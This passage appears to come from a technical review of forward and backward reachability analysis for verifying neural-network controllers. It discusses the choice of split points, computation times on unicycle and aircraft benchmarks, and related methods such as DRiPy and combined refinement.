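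Adding the times counts the forward steps twice, though. A program that stored the forward sets could reuse them for the second property, which would improve the split's result on the unicycle. On the aircraft, the split would still be slower than the forward run that settles both properties, because the reach property alone took longer than that run.

The forward tool also finished all nine proofs on its own, so the results show that a split can save time, but not that it can certify loops the forward tool can't. The results also don't include the sizes of the sets at the step where the two directions meet, so it is unclear how much excess the split removed. Akinwande and colleagues developed both the method and the forward tool they compared it with, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison independently.

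The unicycle's avoid test was probably easy for the backward sets. The unsafe set is a square around the origin that extends to 0.2 on each axis, and the goal begins at 1.5 on each axis. The reach proof guarantees that the car is in the goal at step 50, so it could have been in the unsafe square during the last three steps only if it covered 1.3 units on each axis in at most 0.6 seconds. That takes more than 2 units per second on each axis, while the goal only allows speeds up to 0.5. Even a loose box would be good enough for these steps, so a forward method like Rober and How's CARV, which does heavy computation only when a box touches an obstacle, might have proved the avoid property just as quickly.

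The aircraft is a harder test. Its unsafe set is only 0.05 away from the goal set in one orientation variable and 0.15 in another, and the two sets overlap in the remaining four variables, so the backward sets need to be tight. The saving was smaller.

### Choosing the number of backward steps

Akinwande and colleagues set the three splits by hand and always gave the forward analysis at least 75% of the horizon. They favoured the forward analysis because a backward step generally takes more computation, since its optimisation problem contains the forward problem.

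Computation time can rise steeply with extra backward steps. For the small unicycle controller, the whole proof of the avoid property took 292 seconds with three backward steps. In the separate test, DRiPy's five backward steps took 1,898 seconds for the same controller, longer than the complete forward proof, but only 125 seconds for the medium controller. The best split can therefore depend on the network, even when the physics, the obstacle and the horizon stay the same.

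On the aircraft, the 75% rule may have assigned too many steps to forward analysis. If the first eight forward steps took the same time in both runs, the last two took at least 2,979 seconds with the small controller. Five backward steps took 1,166 seconds in the separate test. Replacing more of the late forward steps might have saved more time, provided the forward set at step 5 still did not intersect the backward sets. The paper doesn't test this, and leaves an automatic choice of the split to future work.

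The split can differ for each possible collision time. To rule out a collision at step t, the analyst needs only one step j at which F(j) and P(−(t − j)) don't overlap. In the four-step example, the forward boxes alone rule out collisions at steps 1, 2 and 3, and ruling out a collision at step 4 requires only one backward step. A sensible procedure would be to run forward until a box touches the unsafe set or a step takes too long, then add backward steps one at a time until the forward and backward sets no longer overlap.

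The best place to split the horizon also depends on how the controller moves nearby states. If it first draws them together, which favors forward analysis, and later steers them away from the obstacle, which favors backward analysis, the natural place to split is between those two phases. The three FaBRIC benchmarks don't test this well because their initial sets are small, so the trajectories probably stay close together throughout. The ground robot that can pass its obstacle on either side would be a better test.

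### Using one direction to narrow the other

The two directions can also help each other without dividing the horizon. Neural network verifiers already combined forward and backward passes through a network's layers to tighten the bounds on its neurons. *Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems by Combining Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this combination to control loops. According to Akinwande and colleagues, it uses both directions for domain refinement in loops with linear dynamics.

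Any trajectory from the initial set to the unsafe set must lie in the forward set F(t) at every step t, so a backward analysis can ignore states outside F(t) and relax the network over a region that is often far smaller than the operating domain. For the aircraft, the operating domain has a volume of about 593,000 and the initial set a volume of 0.001, so even a loose forward box could be a much better starting point than the domain.

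DRiPy would then also no longer need an operating domain chosen in advance, since a forward over-approximation contains every state the loop can reach from the initial set. But the backward sets would be valid only for that initial set, so the analyst couldn't reuse them for other starting regions.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, also from March 2026, uses a single set for both directions. The set contains every pair of a starting state and the state that the loop reaches a given number of steps later. Restricting the starting state to the initial set gives the forward set, and restricting the later state to the unsafe set gives the backward one. If no pair satisfies both restrictions, the loop can't reach the unsafe set at that step. This check needs no meeting point or boxes, but it describes all the steps at once, so the number of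 binary variables grows with the horizon, as in a fully symbolic calculation.
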